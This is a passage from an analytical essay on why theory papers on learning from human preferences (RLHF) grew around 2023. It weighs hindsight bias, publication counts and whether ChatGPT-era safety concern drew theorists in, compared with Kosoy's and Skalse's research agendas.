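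The ratings could also be biased by hindsight, since RLHF may look like a good fit only because theorists succeeded with it. The earlier theorems on dueling bandits and ranking are good evidence against this for RLHF. The rating of Skalse's agenda is more doubtful, because the main evidence for its fit is his own judgment that it is tractable. Lowering that rating would undo the conclusion about fit and safety together. It still wouldn't support the claim that safety concern was enough, because if that were true, the agenda would have grown whatever its fit.

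By an informal count, theory papers on learning from preferences went from about one a year to at least seven in 2023. Machine learning as a whole was growing too, but many times too slowly to explain this increase. Silva's figures imply that the ten conferences published about 6,800 papers in 2020 and 20,000 in 2025, which is growth of about 24% a year.

A harder objection is that ChatGPT alarmed theorists in 2023 who had previously ignored AI safety. The timing is evidence against this for the first paper, which Zhu and colleagues posted in January 2023, months before Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers issued their best-known public warnings. New concern apparently hadn't drawn theorists to Kosoy's and Skalse's agendas by 2025, but this is weak evidence against the objection, because a newly worried theorist would naturally start with the method in the news rather than an agenda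 that hardly anyone had mentioned. Comparing topics can't show whether theorists who joined later in 2023 or in 2024 were worried about safety or simply interested in ChatGPT.
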